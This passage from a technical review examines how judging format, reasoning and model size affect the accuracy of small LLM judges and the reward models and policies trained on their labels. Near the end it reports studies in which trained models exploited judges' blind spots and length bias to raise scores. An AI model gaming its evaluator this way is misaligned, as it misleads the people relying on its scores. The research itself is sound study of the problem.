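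A developer can also use extra computation to run a larger model instead of adding thinking. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 77.9% with thinking, and the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% without it. Thinking multiplied the smaller judge's computation by 1.8 on average over the four categories. The larger judge needs about 2.4 times as much computation as the smaller one without thinking, if computation is proportional to size. The two options are close, so a developer could reasonably choose either.

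None of the additions used token probabilities. In *TrustJudge*, switching from written verdicts to token probabilities raised a 3-billion-parameter judge's score by almost 7 points on a different test. The Qwen judges sampled their verdicts, so a fairer baseline that used token probabilities might have narrowed the 10-point lead that thinking gave.

### Prompted and trained reasoning in the same models

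The Qwen results come from models already trained to reason, while the claim about small judges came from prompting models to reason. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested both trained and prompted reasoning on the same two models, again using RewardBench.

For the prompted version, they simply asked each model to reason before choosing an answer. To train the reasoning, they first selected 707 difficult and varied preference pairs. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote a rationale for each, and the small judges learned to imitate these. In a second stage, the judges practiced on about 10,000 pairs with known preferences. In one version of this stage, the judge writes several rationales for a pair, and training makes the ones that lead to the correct verdict more likely. In another, a second model writes good and bad rationales for the judge to learn from. Huang and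 colleagues report whichever version worked better:

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, verdict only | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| No training, prompted reasoning | 58.8% | 77.5% |
| Imitation of 707 rationales | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Both stages of reasoning training | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Training on verdicts without reasoning | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier trained on the preferences | 83.9% | 77.3% |

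Prompted reasoning lowered Llama's score by 10 points but made no difference to that of Qwen, which is slightly smaller. So it doesn't hurt all judges of about that size. More than half of Llama's loss came from safety pairs, where it fell from 76.5% to 50.8%. Llama may have refused to discuss harmful requests or failed to reach a readable verdict, but Huang and colleagues don't report the cause. It lost 4 to 6 points in the other three categories.

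Wang, Zhang and Choi got the opposite result with Llama 3.1 8B, using the same benchmark and also asking the judge which of two answers was better. The two Llama models were almost level without reasoning, but with it Llama 3.1 was 15 points ahead. Both have 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap. The models are different versions, the prompts differ, and Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged probabilities over both answer orders, whereas Huang and colleagues used written verdicts. A single result for "an 8B judge with reasoning" is therefore weak evidence of how another developer's 8B judge will perform, or how the same judge will perform when it scores answers one at a time.

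After training, both of Huang and colleagues' judges did much better with reasoning than they had without it. By the earlier arithmetic, reasoning helps when the rationales are right more often than the judge's initial lean, and the second stage trains for that. But the judges also learned which answers people prefer, which can help without reasoning. With a classifier trained on the same preferences, Llama reached 83.9%, compared with 84.1% with reasoning. Qwen reached 83.5% when trained on verdicts alone, within 2 points of its reasoning version. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the preference data. Still, reasoning worked well for both models, while each alternative worked well for only one.

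The rationales also didn't need to be long. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long chain of reasoning followed by a short explanation, and Huang and colleagues kept only the explanation. At least with this kind of training, imitating the stronger model's full output was worse than not imitating it at all. Llama reached 84.1% when it learned from the explanations alone, 80.8% when it skipped the imitation stage and 78.7% when it learned from the full outputs.

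An additional task lowered the smaller judge's score but not the larger one's. In some runs, the judge also had to rate how strongly it preferred the chosen answer, from 1 to 3, and received a reward for that rating. With this reward, Qwen 2.5 32B's score rose from 89.5% to 90.5%, while Llama 3 8B's fell from 84.1% to 81.3%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra goal confused the weaker model. However, the two models differ in family as well as size, and the larger model's one-point gain is small.

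Weak judges may be especially vulnerable to bad rationales because they are poor at telling sound reasoning from fluent writing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested judges that could read the reasoning of the model that wrote the answer. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges could use some of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked good misled them too. The judges in this test did not write the reasoning themselves, but a judge that follows its own rationale faces a similar problem.

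### Larger judges and the amount of reasoning

With trained reasoning, the pattern across sizes can reverse, so that thinking helps smaller judges more consistently than larger ones. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges that process both images and text and apply several criteria to each answer. It compared the model families InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL at about 8 and 30 billion parameters. Thinking improved both 8-billion-parameter judges on every measure. At about 30 billion, it made no significant difference to InternVL3.5, and it helped Qwen3-VL on reasoning problems but slightly hurt it on open-ended ones.

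The researchers suggest that the larger models could already apply the criteria without writing out their reasoning, and that more thinking may have amplified their biases. They turned thinking on and off in the same InternVL3.5 model but compared two separately trained variants of Qwen3-VL, so some of the differences between those variants could come from other parts of the training. In both families, thinking helped more on problems with a checkable answer, as it did for the small Qwen 3 judges.

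The 8-billion judges in this test are larger than any of the three Qwen 3 models, which may reconcile the two results. On hard chat, thinking helped very little at 0.6 billion parameters and a great deal at 4 billion. If the gain keeps growing until the judge can do most of the task without reasoning first, and then shrinks, comparing 0.6 with 4 billion would suggest that reasoning helps larger judges more, while comparing 8 with 30 billion would suggest that it helps them less. On ordinary chat, the gain was already shrinking at 0.6 billion. This explanation remains a guess because no single test covers the whole range of sizes with one task and one model family.

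Developers can also set how much recent commercial models reason. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to judge each step taken by AI agents that operate a computer. Larger models generally agreed with people more, but the improvement leveled off. More reasoning generally helped too, and a smaller model with more reasoning often beat a larger one with less, at a lower price.

However, the models sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little. The researchers suggest that a low setting may cut the reasoning off, so the judge bases its verdict on an incomplete argument. If so, a developer who compares no reasoning with the lowest setting could wrongly conclude that reasoning hurts the judge.

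For two of the models, more reasoning also generally lowered agreement on whether the agent's current subgoal was feasible. Some questions about an agent's steps have no clear answer. If the agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge can make a good case either that the step was progress or that it wasn't. A more capable judge can argue either side better, but that doesn't make it more likely to choose the side a human rater chose.

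## Training experiments: which labels produce better models

Judge accuracy doesn't measure the confidence that a reward model learns from, so developers have to train a model on each format's labels and compare the results to find out which format gives the most useful labels. This costs far more than a benchmark test, and most existing experiments changed other things besides the format.

### Soft, hard and limited labels

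Bai and colleagues trained models on harmlessness labels made with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. If so, a label of 0.55 against 0.45 correctly marked a pair as nearly even, while a hard label would have treated the preference as certain.

When the judge reasoned first, it usually named the better answer before giving its verdict, so nearly every probability was close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% improved the results further.

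The way a reward model learns helps explain why this works. Let p be the label's probability for answer A, and d the reward model's number for A minus its number for B. Training reduces

```
loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d))
```

This is lowest when σ(d) = p, which means a gap of d = log(p/(1 − p)):

| Label for A | Gap that fits it best |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 |
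| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 1 | No finite gap |

With a hard label, a wider gap always fits better, so training keeps widening it. With a limit of 60%, the best gap is never more than 0.4, and the model being trained gains less from exaggerating whatever the judge liked. Bai and colleagues found that even with the limit, models trained for too long could still be overly harsh, or add stock phrases of reassurance to most of their replies to harmful requests.

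The limit doesn't restore the information that reasoning removed. If every probability is near 0 or 1, nearly every limited label is 0.4 or 0.6, which is a hard label with a smaller gap. The limit may also have helped by giving helpfulness more influence relative to harmlessness, because the same reward model learned helpfulness from human comparisons and the limit made the gaps for harmlessness smaller.

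These findings about soft, hard and limited labels are qualitative. Bai and colleagues list them among changes that seemed to produce better and more varied responses, but give no scores. They did measure the effect of reasoning, by having crowdworkers compare the trained models in conversation. The model trained on labels made with reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. But its labels came from a different judge, which had been through RLHF, and used limited probabilities instead of ordinary soft ones, so the small difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

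### Labels from a small judge

Lee and colleagues tested how much a less accurate judge harms the trained model. They started from a PaLM 2 XS model fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts, and trained it with labels from either the largest or the smallest PaLM 2 judge. People then compared the trained models' summaries with those of the starting model, the baseline:

| Judge | Label accuracy | Reward model accuracy | Preferred to baseline | Adjusted for length |
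|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The small judge's labels were 15 points less accurate than the large judge's, but the model trained on them won only 3 points less often. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it disappeared after an adjustment for summary length. In a separate experiment, a model trained with the same large judge and prompt beat the baseline 67% of the time, so a gap of 3 points is within the variation between experiments.

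The reward model trained on the small judge's labels agreed with people 4 points more often than the labels did. The comparison is rough because the two accuracies come from different pairs. The label accuracy comes from the easier, high-confidence pairs, so the true improvement may be larger. Some of the improvement may come from starting with a model that had already learned to write such summaries.

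### The judge's score as the reward

Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model and used the small judge's expected score for each new summary as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. Against the model trained on the same judge's pairwise labels, the new model won 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

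The experiment changed several things at once, so its result is not clear evidence for pointwise grading with small judges. The judge scored one summary instead of comparing two, and answered immediately instead of reasoning first. The experiment also removed the reward model, which fits later summaries less and less well. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the reward model explains the improvement.

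The judging format could also explain this result. This judge had a strong position bias when it compared summaries, which can't arise when it scores one summary at a time. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that small judges were usually most accurate when they scored one answer without reasoning. However, Lee and colleagues don't report how accurate the pointwise scores were. A developer could separate the two explanations by using the pointwise scores to label pairs and training a reward model on those labels. If the new model did as well as the one trained directly on the scores, the format would be the main explanation.

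For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same saved copy of PaLM 2 XS. The model trained with direct scoring beat the baseline 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the model trained with a reward model based on the large judge's labels, as Lee and colleagues also report in their conference slides. The 3-point difference could be chance, but a much smaller judge did about as well as the large one.

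By contrast, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), consider it essential that the judge be sufficiently stronger than the model it trains. They trained models on mathematics, physics and following instructions, using a judge that reasons about several answers together. They also found that a judge trained on the model's own answers worked better than larger judges that they only prompted.

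The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. A model can probably recognize a better summary without being able to write one reliably, but it may need to be able to solve the problem itself to find a mistake in a hard derivation. Lee and colleagues' baseline had also never been through reinforcement learning, so there was a lot that even a rough signal could improve.

### One judge and two prompts

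In another experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the large judge and the training method the same and changed only the prompt. One set of labels came from short instructions without reasoning, and the other from detailed instructions with reasoning:

| | Short, no reasoning | Detailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Trained model preferred to baseline | 63% | 67% |
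| Trained models compared directly | 41% | 59% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 45% | 55% |

A 1.9-point gain in label accuracy came with a clear preference for the trained model's summaries, though about half of that preference disappears after adjusting for length. The detailed instructions alone accounted for all but 0.6 points of the accuracy gain, so the experiment can't show how much reasoning contributed. Each prompt had only one trained model, so some of the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs.

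The reward models ranked the other way round. The one trained on the less accurate labels agreed with people more often on new pairs, yet it produced the worse summaries. Comparisons between human and AI labels show a similar mismatch:

| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | People preferred each 50% of the time |
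| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | People preferred the AI-trained one 52% of the time |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% harmless with human labels, 88% with AI labels |

Part of the human labels' advantage in accuracy comes from the test itself, because the reward models were tested on more human labels of the same kind. That can't explain the result with two prompts, where the same judge produced both sets of labels.

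The pairs used in the test are a more likely cause. They contain existing summaries, but during training the reward model scores whatever the new model writes, including text unlike anything in the test. A reward model that is right slightly more often on existing summaries can still give a high score to some kind of bad summary, and the new model will learn to write that kind if it is easy to write. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a model with it and have people evaluate the result.

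### Random errors and consistent bias

Labels that are wrong more than a third of the time can still train a useful model if the errors are random. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability q, and the judge's label reverses their choice with probability e, regardless of what the answers contain. The label then favors A with probability

```
(1 − e)·q + e·(1 − q) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)·(q − 0.5)
```

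If the judge's errors are random and its error rate e is below 0.5, the labels favor A more than half the time whenever people do, though by a smaller margin. For a judge with 62.7% accuracy, e is about 0.37, and about a quarter of the original margin remains. On 100 similar pairs, the majority of such labels would be right about 99% of the time. A reward model benefits similarly, because it has to fit many pairs with the same parameters and can't easily fit random errors.

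A developer needs more labels from a less accurate judge to reach the same precision. The number needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the judge's error rate, so a judge with 62.7% accuracy must provide about five times as many labels as one with 78%. This calculation counts every disagreement with a human label as the judge's mistake, though some occur because people disagree with each other.

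Now suppose another judge always picks the longer summary, and the longer one is better 62.7% of the time. Its accuracy is the same, but its errors have a pattern that the reward model can learn, and more labels only reinforce that pattern. The new model then learns to write longer summaries because they get a higher reward. Once it starts padding them, length predicts quality even less well than it did in the original pairs.

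Lee and colleagues' baseline model wrote summaries that averaged 132 characters. The model trained on the large judge's labels averaged 164 and the one trained on human labels averaged 161, so the bias toward longer summaries isn't specific to AI judges. Adjusting for length lowered both trained models' win rates against the baseline by 12 points.

Position bias is different because the reward model can't learn it. The model scores one summary at a time, with no information about which came second. If the order is unrelated to the content, a strong position bias acts mostly like random error, and averaging over both orders makes many of the affected labels nearly even, so they have little influence. This may be why the smallest PaLM 2 judge was so useful in training, since its most obvious weakness was a preference for the second position.

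When the judge's score is itself the reward, the training algorithm also affects which biases matter. Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each compares with the group:

```
learning signal = (score − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Scoring every answer two points too high doesn't change this signal, because the extra points cancel out. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this and also shows that a judge adds no information about which answer is better when it gives every answer in a group the same score.

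Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between expected scores. Suppose four of eight answers get 7.02 and the other four get 6.98. Their signals are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 9 and 5. Written scores would all have been 7, and the model would have learned nothing from them. With expected scores, the judge's faint preference affects training as much as a strong one would, which helps if the preference is for quality and hurts if it is for length.

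### Training runs that change only the format

Few experiments change the judging format and keep everything else fixed, and they are especially hard to find with small judges. A few come close to isolating one part of the format. Earlier sections described comparing written scores with expected scores as training labels, using small pairwise judges as a reward, and taking labels from a judge's internal activations.

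Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, ran a broader test, using GRPO to train models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and the reward was based on the total weight of the criteria the judge marked as met. The judges were Qwen 2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. In the standard format, the judge took one criterion at a time, wrote a critique and then answered true or false. Zhang and colleagues changed one part of this setup at a time. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models on four sets of questions.

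These are the average grades over both trained models and all four sets, on a scale where 1 is the best:

| Judging format | 3B judge | 20B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true or false | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| True or false only | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| True or false, then critique | 0.359 | 0.353 |
| Critique, then a rating from 0 to 10 | 0.344 | 0.363 |
| All criteria in one prompt | 0.329 | 0.348 |

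With the small judge, giving the verdict before the critique produced better models than the reverse order in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small judge's inaccurate critique can mislead its verdict. This would fit the claim that reasoning first hurts small judges, but the results for "true or false only", the format with no critique, complicate that claim. A critique written after the verdict can't affect it, so "true or false only" and the verdict-then-critique format should give similar rewards. Yet their rewards differ by 0.010, slightly more than the 0.008 between "true or false only" and the standard format.

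The 0.010 must come from the prompt's wording or chance, and the 0.008 could too. Writing a critique first was better than writing none in three cases, worse in four and equal in one. The order of verdict and critique hardly mattered for the 20B judge, possibly because GPT-OSS models are trained to reason and may have reasoned before replying in every format.

The rating scale is the clearest case of less accurate labels producing better models. The 20B judge's ratings from 0 to 10 agreed with labels from three stronger models less often than its true-or-false verdicts did, but training on the ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fewer ties. If six of eight answers get the same reward, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and GRPO cannot favor the best of those six. Ratings also reduced ties with the 3B judge, but they produced the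 better model in only three of eight comparisons, since finer distinctions help only if the judge can make them reliably.

Putting all the criteria in one prompt required fewer calls but usually made the judge less accurate. Accuracy fell more for the 3B judge, which marked more criteria as met. Models trained on labels from the combined prompt did worse in ten of sixteen comparisons.

Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The grader is also a model, from the same family as the 20B judge, so it may share some of that judge's preferences. Even so, models trained on labels from the small judge in its best format got about the same grades as models trained on labels from the large judge in the standard format.

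### Similar agreement, different trained models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that had been trained for the task. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as correct and trained Qwen 3 judges to reproduce them. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, either by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and then practicing on scored answers, or by practice alone. Liu and colleagues then used each judge's expected scores to train other models with GRPO, and had GPT-OSS-120B score those models as training went on:

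| Judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning from practice alone | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning from imitation and practice | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning from practice alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning from imitation and practice | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The agreement scores (100 is perfect) were all within about 4 points of each other, and the two 4B judges' scores differed by less than 1 point. Those two judges would have scored almost the same on a benchmark, but the models trained with them developed in opposite directions.

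But when Liu and colleagues read the output of the models whose scores kept rising, they found that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses in GPT-OSS-120B instead of answering well. One of these models also scored very well on a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge. By imitating GPT-OSS-120B, the training judge may have picked up its blind spots along with its standards. In that case, the training judge and the test judge made the same systematic errors, so the test couldn't detect them. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having people evaluate the trained models.

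Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones generally led to a higher peak in scores and a later fall. Reasoning also raised the peak for the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, but scores still fell afterwards. With a small judge, when to stop training may therefore matter as much as the format.

Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with pairwise judges based on Qwen 3 8B. Judges with reasoning were 94.8% accurate, compared with 90.0% for judges without it. The trained models showed the same contrast as in the pointwise test, including exploitation of the judge. The extra comparisons made training take about six times as long as with a pointwise judge.

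## What format does to a measured capability threshold

Labels that were only 62.7% accurate were enough to train a better summarizer, so there is no natural accuracy at which a judge becomes good enough. A developer has to choose a bar, and the format then affects which judges reach it. *CreditAudit* (2026), a paper on choosing between language models, argues that a model's measured capability always depends on how the tester interacts with it, including the instructions and the required form of the answer. For a judge, this means:

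```
accuracy = A(judge, task, format)
The judge passes if A(judge, task, format) ≥ bar
```

The threshold is the capability level of the least capable judge that passes. It can change with the task, the standard for passing or the judging format, even if the models stay the same. The claim that "a judge needs 8 billion parameters" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all three, as well as which 8-billion-parameter model the researchers tested.

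### A bar of 75% on RewardBench

Suppose a developer wants a judge that is at least 75% accurate on RewardBench. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four judges in twelve formats, and GPT-4o passes in all of them. The three small judges' results include these:

| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Prometheus 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, expected score, no reasoning | 79.3% | 75.2% | 72.1% |
| Pointwise, expected score, reasoning | 72.7% | 64.6% | 63.8% |
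| Pointwise, written score, no reasoning | 72.2% | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Pairwise scoring, expected scores, no reasoning | 76.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| Pairwise scoring, written scores, no reasoning | 75.2% | 68.7% | 68.9% |
| Pairwise ranking, expected verdict, reasoning | 74.2% | 69.7% | 63.9% |
| Pairwise ranking, written verdict, no reasoning | 58.9% | 48.2% | 53.8% |

Mistral fails in every format, but a developer who used pointwise expected scores without reasoning would accept Llama. A developer who kept only the most likely score, or who used any version of pairwise ranking, would reject Llama.

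The margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, so Prometheus's 75.2% and Llama's 74.2% are too close to the threshold to be certain. Llama's 79.3% is a clear pass and its 58.9% is a clear failure, although both scores come from the same pairs.

The number of formats in which each judge passes also depends on the bar and the benchmark:

| Judge | RewardBench, 70% bar | RewardBench, 75% bar | RewardBench, 80% bar | MT-Bench, 75% bar |
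|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Format matters most when the threshold is close to what a judge can do. With an 80% threshold on RewardBench, format doesn't change whether any of the four judges passes. On the hard chat pairs alone, a 75% threshold is close to GPT-4o's limit. GPT-4o passes when it scores answers one at a time or ranks them, but fails with 69–71% in all four versions of pairwise scoring. None of the small judges comes near 75% on these pairs.

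Smaller choices can also decide whether a model passes. With the same pointwise prompt and no reasoning, Llama gets 73.6% if the developer takes the median of its score distribution and 75.0% if they round the expected score to a whole number. On a 99-point scale instead of a 9-point one, the median gives 76.5%, which passes.

These judges come from different families, so comparing them doesn't show how a threshold measured in parameters would move, but comparing the Qwen 3 judges does. If the pass mark is a 75% average across RewardBench's four categories, the smallest of the three Qwen 3 sizes that passes with the plain prompt has 4 billion parameters. Adding examples, rubrics, reference answers or repeated verdicts doesn't change that threshold, but thinking lowers it to 1.7 billion.

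*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* nevertheless describes a clear capability threshold and places the 0.6-billion-parameter model below it on hard chat and safety. The safety conclusion depends on the prompt, as the results with seven examples showed. The evidence is firmer for hard chat, where the model scored between 44.5% and 48.9% across all eight ways of asking, although none of them used token probabilities.

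### A format chosen on the largest judge

Researchers who compare sizes often settle on one prompt first, and it is natural to develop that prompt on the best model available. Lee and colleagues' comparison of PaLM 2 sizes used the prompt that had worked best for the largest. This can make small judges look worse than they are. On RewardBench, GPT-4o did best with pairwise ranking, expected verdicts and no reasoning. If a researcher chose that format for everyone, the results would be:

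| Judge | Best of its twelve formats | GPT-4o's best format | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 68.6% | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 59.1% | 13.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 48.8% | 26.4 |

The gap between GPT-4o and Llama doubles, from 11 points to 22. A reasoning prompt can cause the same error. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o does best when it reasons before ranking. Mistral scores 73.5% in that format and would fail a 75% bar, but it would pass with pairwise scoring and no reasoning, where it scores 80.4%.

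Choosing the format by testing a small judge would have done less harm here. All three small judges did best on RewardBench with pointwise expected scores and no reasoning, and GPT-4o loses only 2.5 points in that format. Format may affect large judges less, as the task-demand argument predicts. But the evidence comes from only one large model, and the result could reverse on a hard task where long reasoning helps.

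### Gradual improvement that looks sudden

The way researchers count correct answers can also make a threshold look sharper than it is. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. Judging ability would be emergent in this sense if it suddenly appeared at a certain model size.

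Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of correct digits rises steadily from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5. But the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like an ability that appears suddenly.

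"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. It used arithmetic problems and four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only fully correct answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by their distance from the correct ones, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In the BIG-Bench collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

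A written pairwise verdict works like the second of these metrics. Take the earlier model of position bias, with a bias of 1, and suppose for simplicity that every pair has the same quality margin. The developer asks in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as half a point. As the judges improve, their results are:

| Quality margin | Accuracy of written verdicts | Average probability of the better summary |
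|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 0.77 |

Judging ability seems to appear all at once between 0.9 and 1.1 when measured by written verdicts, but it improves slowly throughout when measured by probabilities. Margins differ between real pairs, so the real written-verdict curve would be less abrupt. In published tests of judges, the rise is steeper with written verdicts than with probabilities, but not sudden. In *TrustJudge*, for example, the gap between the smallest and largest Llama judges was about three times as wide with written verdicts as with token probabilities.

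A small test set adds to the illusion. With 200 pairs, chance can move a score near 50% by 7 points either way, so a judge whose true accuracy is 54% looks the same as one that guesses.

Other researchers dispute that the argument covers every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic on which jumps remain after the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports turning points even with continuous metrics, when performance is plotted against how well each model predicts text instead of how many parameters it has.

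The second paper also criticizes one of Schaeffer and colleagues' replacement metrics, the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities (lower is better). Two models that both ignore the question can have very different Brier scores. On a test with four options, a model that always assigns all its probability to the first option would score 1.5, and one that always splits its probability evenly would score 0.75.

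Position bias makes this criticism apply to judges too. A judge that always prefers the first summary has a worse Brier score than one that always gives each a 50% probability, though neither can tell the summaries apart. Brier scores could therefore improve smoothly with judge size because larger judges are less biased, even if they are no better at judging the summaries. Averaging the probabilities over both orders before scoring removes most of this problem.

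### Unreadable verdicts and unknown sizes

If a judge's reply contains no verdict that the program can find, the researchers have to decide how to count it. Suppose a judge gives a readable verdict on 70% of pairs and is right on 80% of those:

| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 56% |
| Ties, worth half a point | 71% |
| Left out | 80% |

With a 75% bar, the judge passes only if researchers exclude unreadable verdicts. The 56% is the accuracy a developer would get from the judge without repairs. The 80% is closer to its ability to judge, but it can be too high, because a judge may fail to finish mainly on difficult pairs. Researchers should report the share of unreadable verdicts alongside the accuracy, and try to reduce it before deciding that the judge is too weak. Prometheus's 0% on RewardBench was a failure of this kind.

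In Wang, Zhang and Choi's test, GPT-4o is the only judge that reaches 80% on RewardBench, and OpenAI has not disclosed its parameter count. Researchers can conclude only that the threshold for 80% lies above these small judges and no higher than GPT-4o, which gives no upper limit in parameters. To state a threshold in parameters, they need a family of open models with several sizes and similar training. Otherwise, they can state it as a named model or as the cost of a verdict.

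Even a model's name may not be enough to identify its capability. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One cause is quantization, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. The network advises evaluators to record the provider and check early results against published scores.

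### A protocol for measuring the threshold

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of benchmark practices for comment (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft. Both cover tests of language models in general, so applying them to judges takes some care.

NAAIMES separates how a model produces its outputs from how evaluators score them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do. When the model is a judge, its verdicts are the outputs, and comparing them with human labels is the scoring. Each judge can therefore have its own prompt, as long as the pairs, labels and rule for ties are the same for all judges.

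Above all, a sound test should run judges of every size in every format. This takes fewer runs than it seems to, because a single run can give both the written and the expected verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi's twelve formats therefore need only six prompts for each judge. The formats should include at least one likely to suit a weak judge, such as pointwise scoring without reasoning, and one likely to suit a strong judge.

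Researchers then choose each judge's best format on one set of pairs and measure its accuracy on another. NAAIMES calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests using a handful of items for exploration and splitting the rest into 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it says the number of items matters more than the percentages.

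For a threshold, the final set should probably be larger than that. Choosing among twelve formats takes relatively few pairs, while deciding whether a judge is above or below a bar can take many. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is:

| Pairs in the final test | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 500 | ±3.8 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 7,200 | ±1.0 point |

A judge that scores 77% on 500 pairs could easily have a true accuracy below a 75% bar. Asking about each pair in both orders doesn't double the sample size, because the two verdicts concern the same summaries. Sampling error matters for claims about similar pairs that the judge has not seen. NIST distinguishes accuracy on those pairs from accuracy on the benchmark itself in a 2026 report on statistics for such tests. If the claim is only about the 500 pairs, and the judge always gives the same verdict when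 given the same prompt, there is no sampling error, but few developers need a judge for pairs that people have already labeled.

Researchers should report two thresholds, one with each judge using its own best format and one with all judges using the same format. If the two agree, format matters little for that task and bar. If they differ, the difference shows how much of the apparent effect of model size depends on the format.

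Comparisons between formats should also take computation into account. For the Qwen 3 judges, multiplying each model's size by the relative computation of its format gives a rough cost, with a 1-billion-parameter judge and the plain prompt counting as 1:

| Judge and format | Cost | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, plain | 0.6 | 51.9% |
| 0.6B, thinking | 1.3 | 62.0% |
| 1.7B, plain | 1.7 | 67.6% |
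| 1.7B, thinking | 3.1 | 77.9% |
| 4B, plain | 4.0 | 79.1% |
| 0.6B, seven examples | 5.4 | 56.4% |
| 4B, thinking | 7.3 | 89.7% |

Thinking cuts the number of parameters needed to reach 75% by more than half, but cuts the computation only from 4.0 to 3.1. The number of parameters matters more to a developer whose hardware has little memory, and the amount of computation matters more to one who pays for it. With seven examples, the smallest judge uses more computation than the plain 4-billion-parameter judge and is still 23 points less accurate.

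The last step is to train models on labels from judges just above and just below the threshold, ideally several times for each judge, and have people compare the models. If the two sets of models are equally good, the threshold was in the wrong place for choosing judges to label training data. This is expensive, but a developer needs to do it only for the few judges near the threshold.

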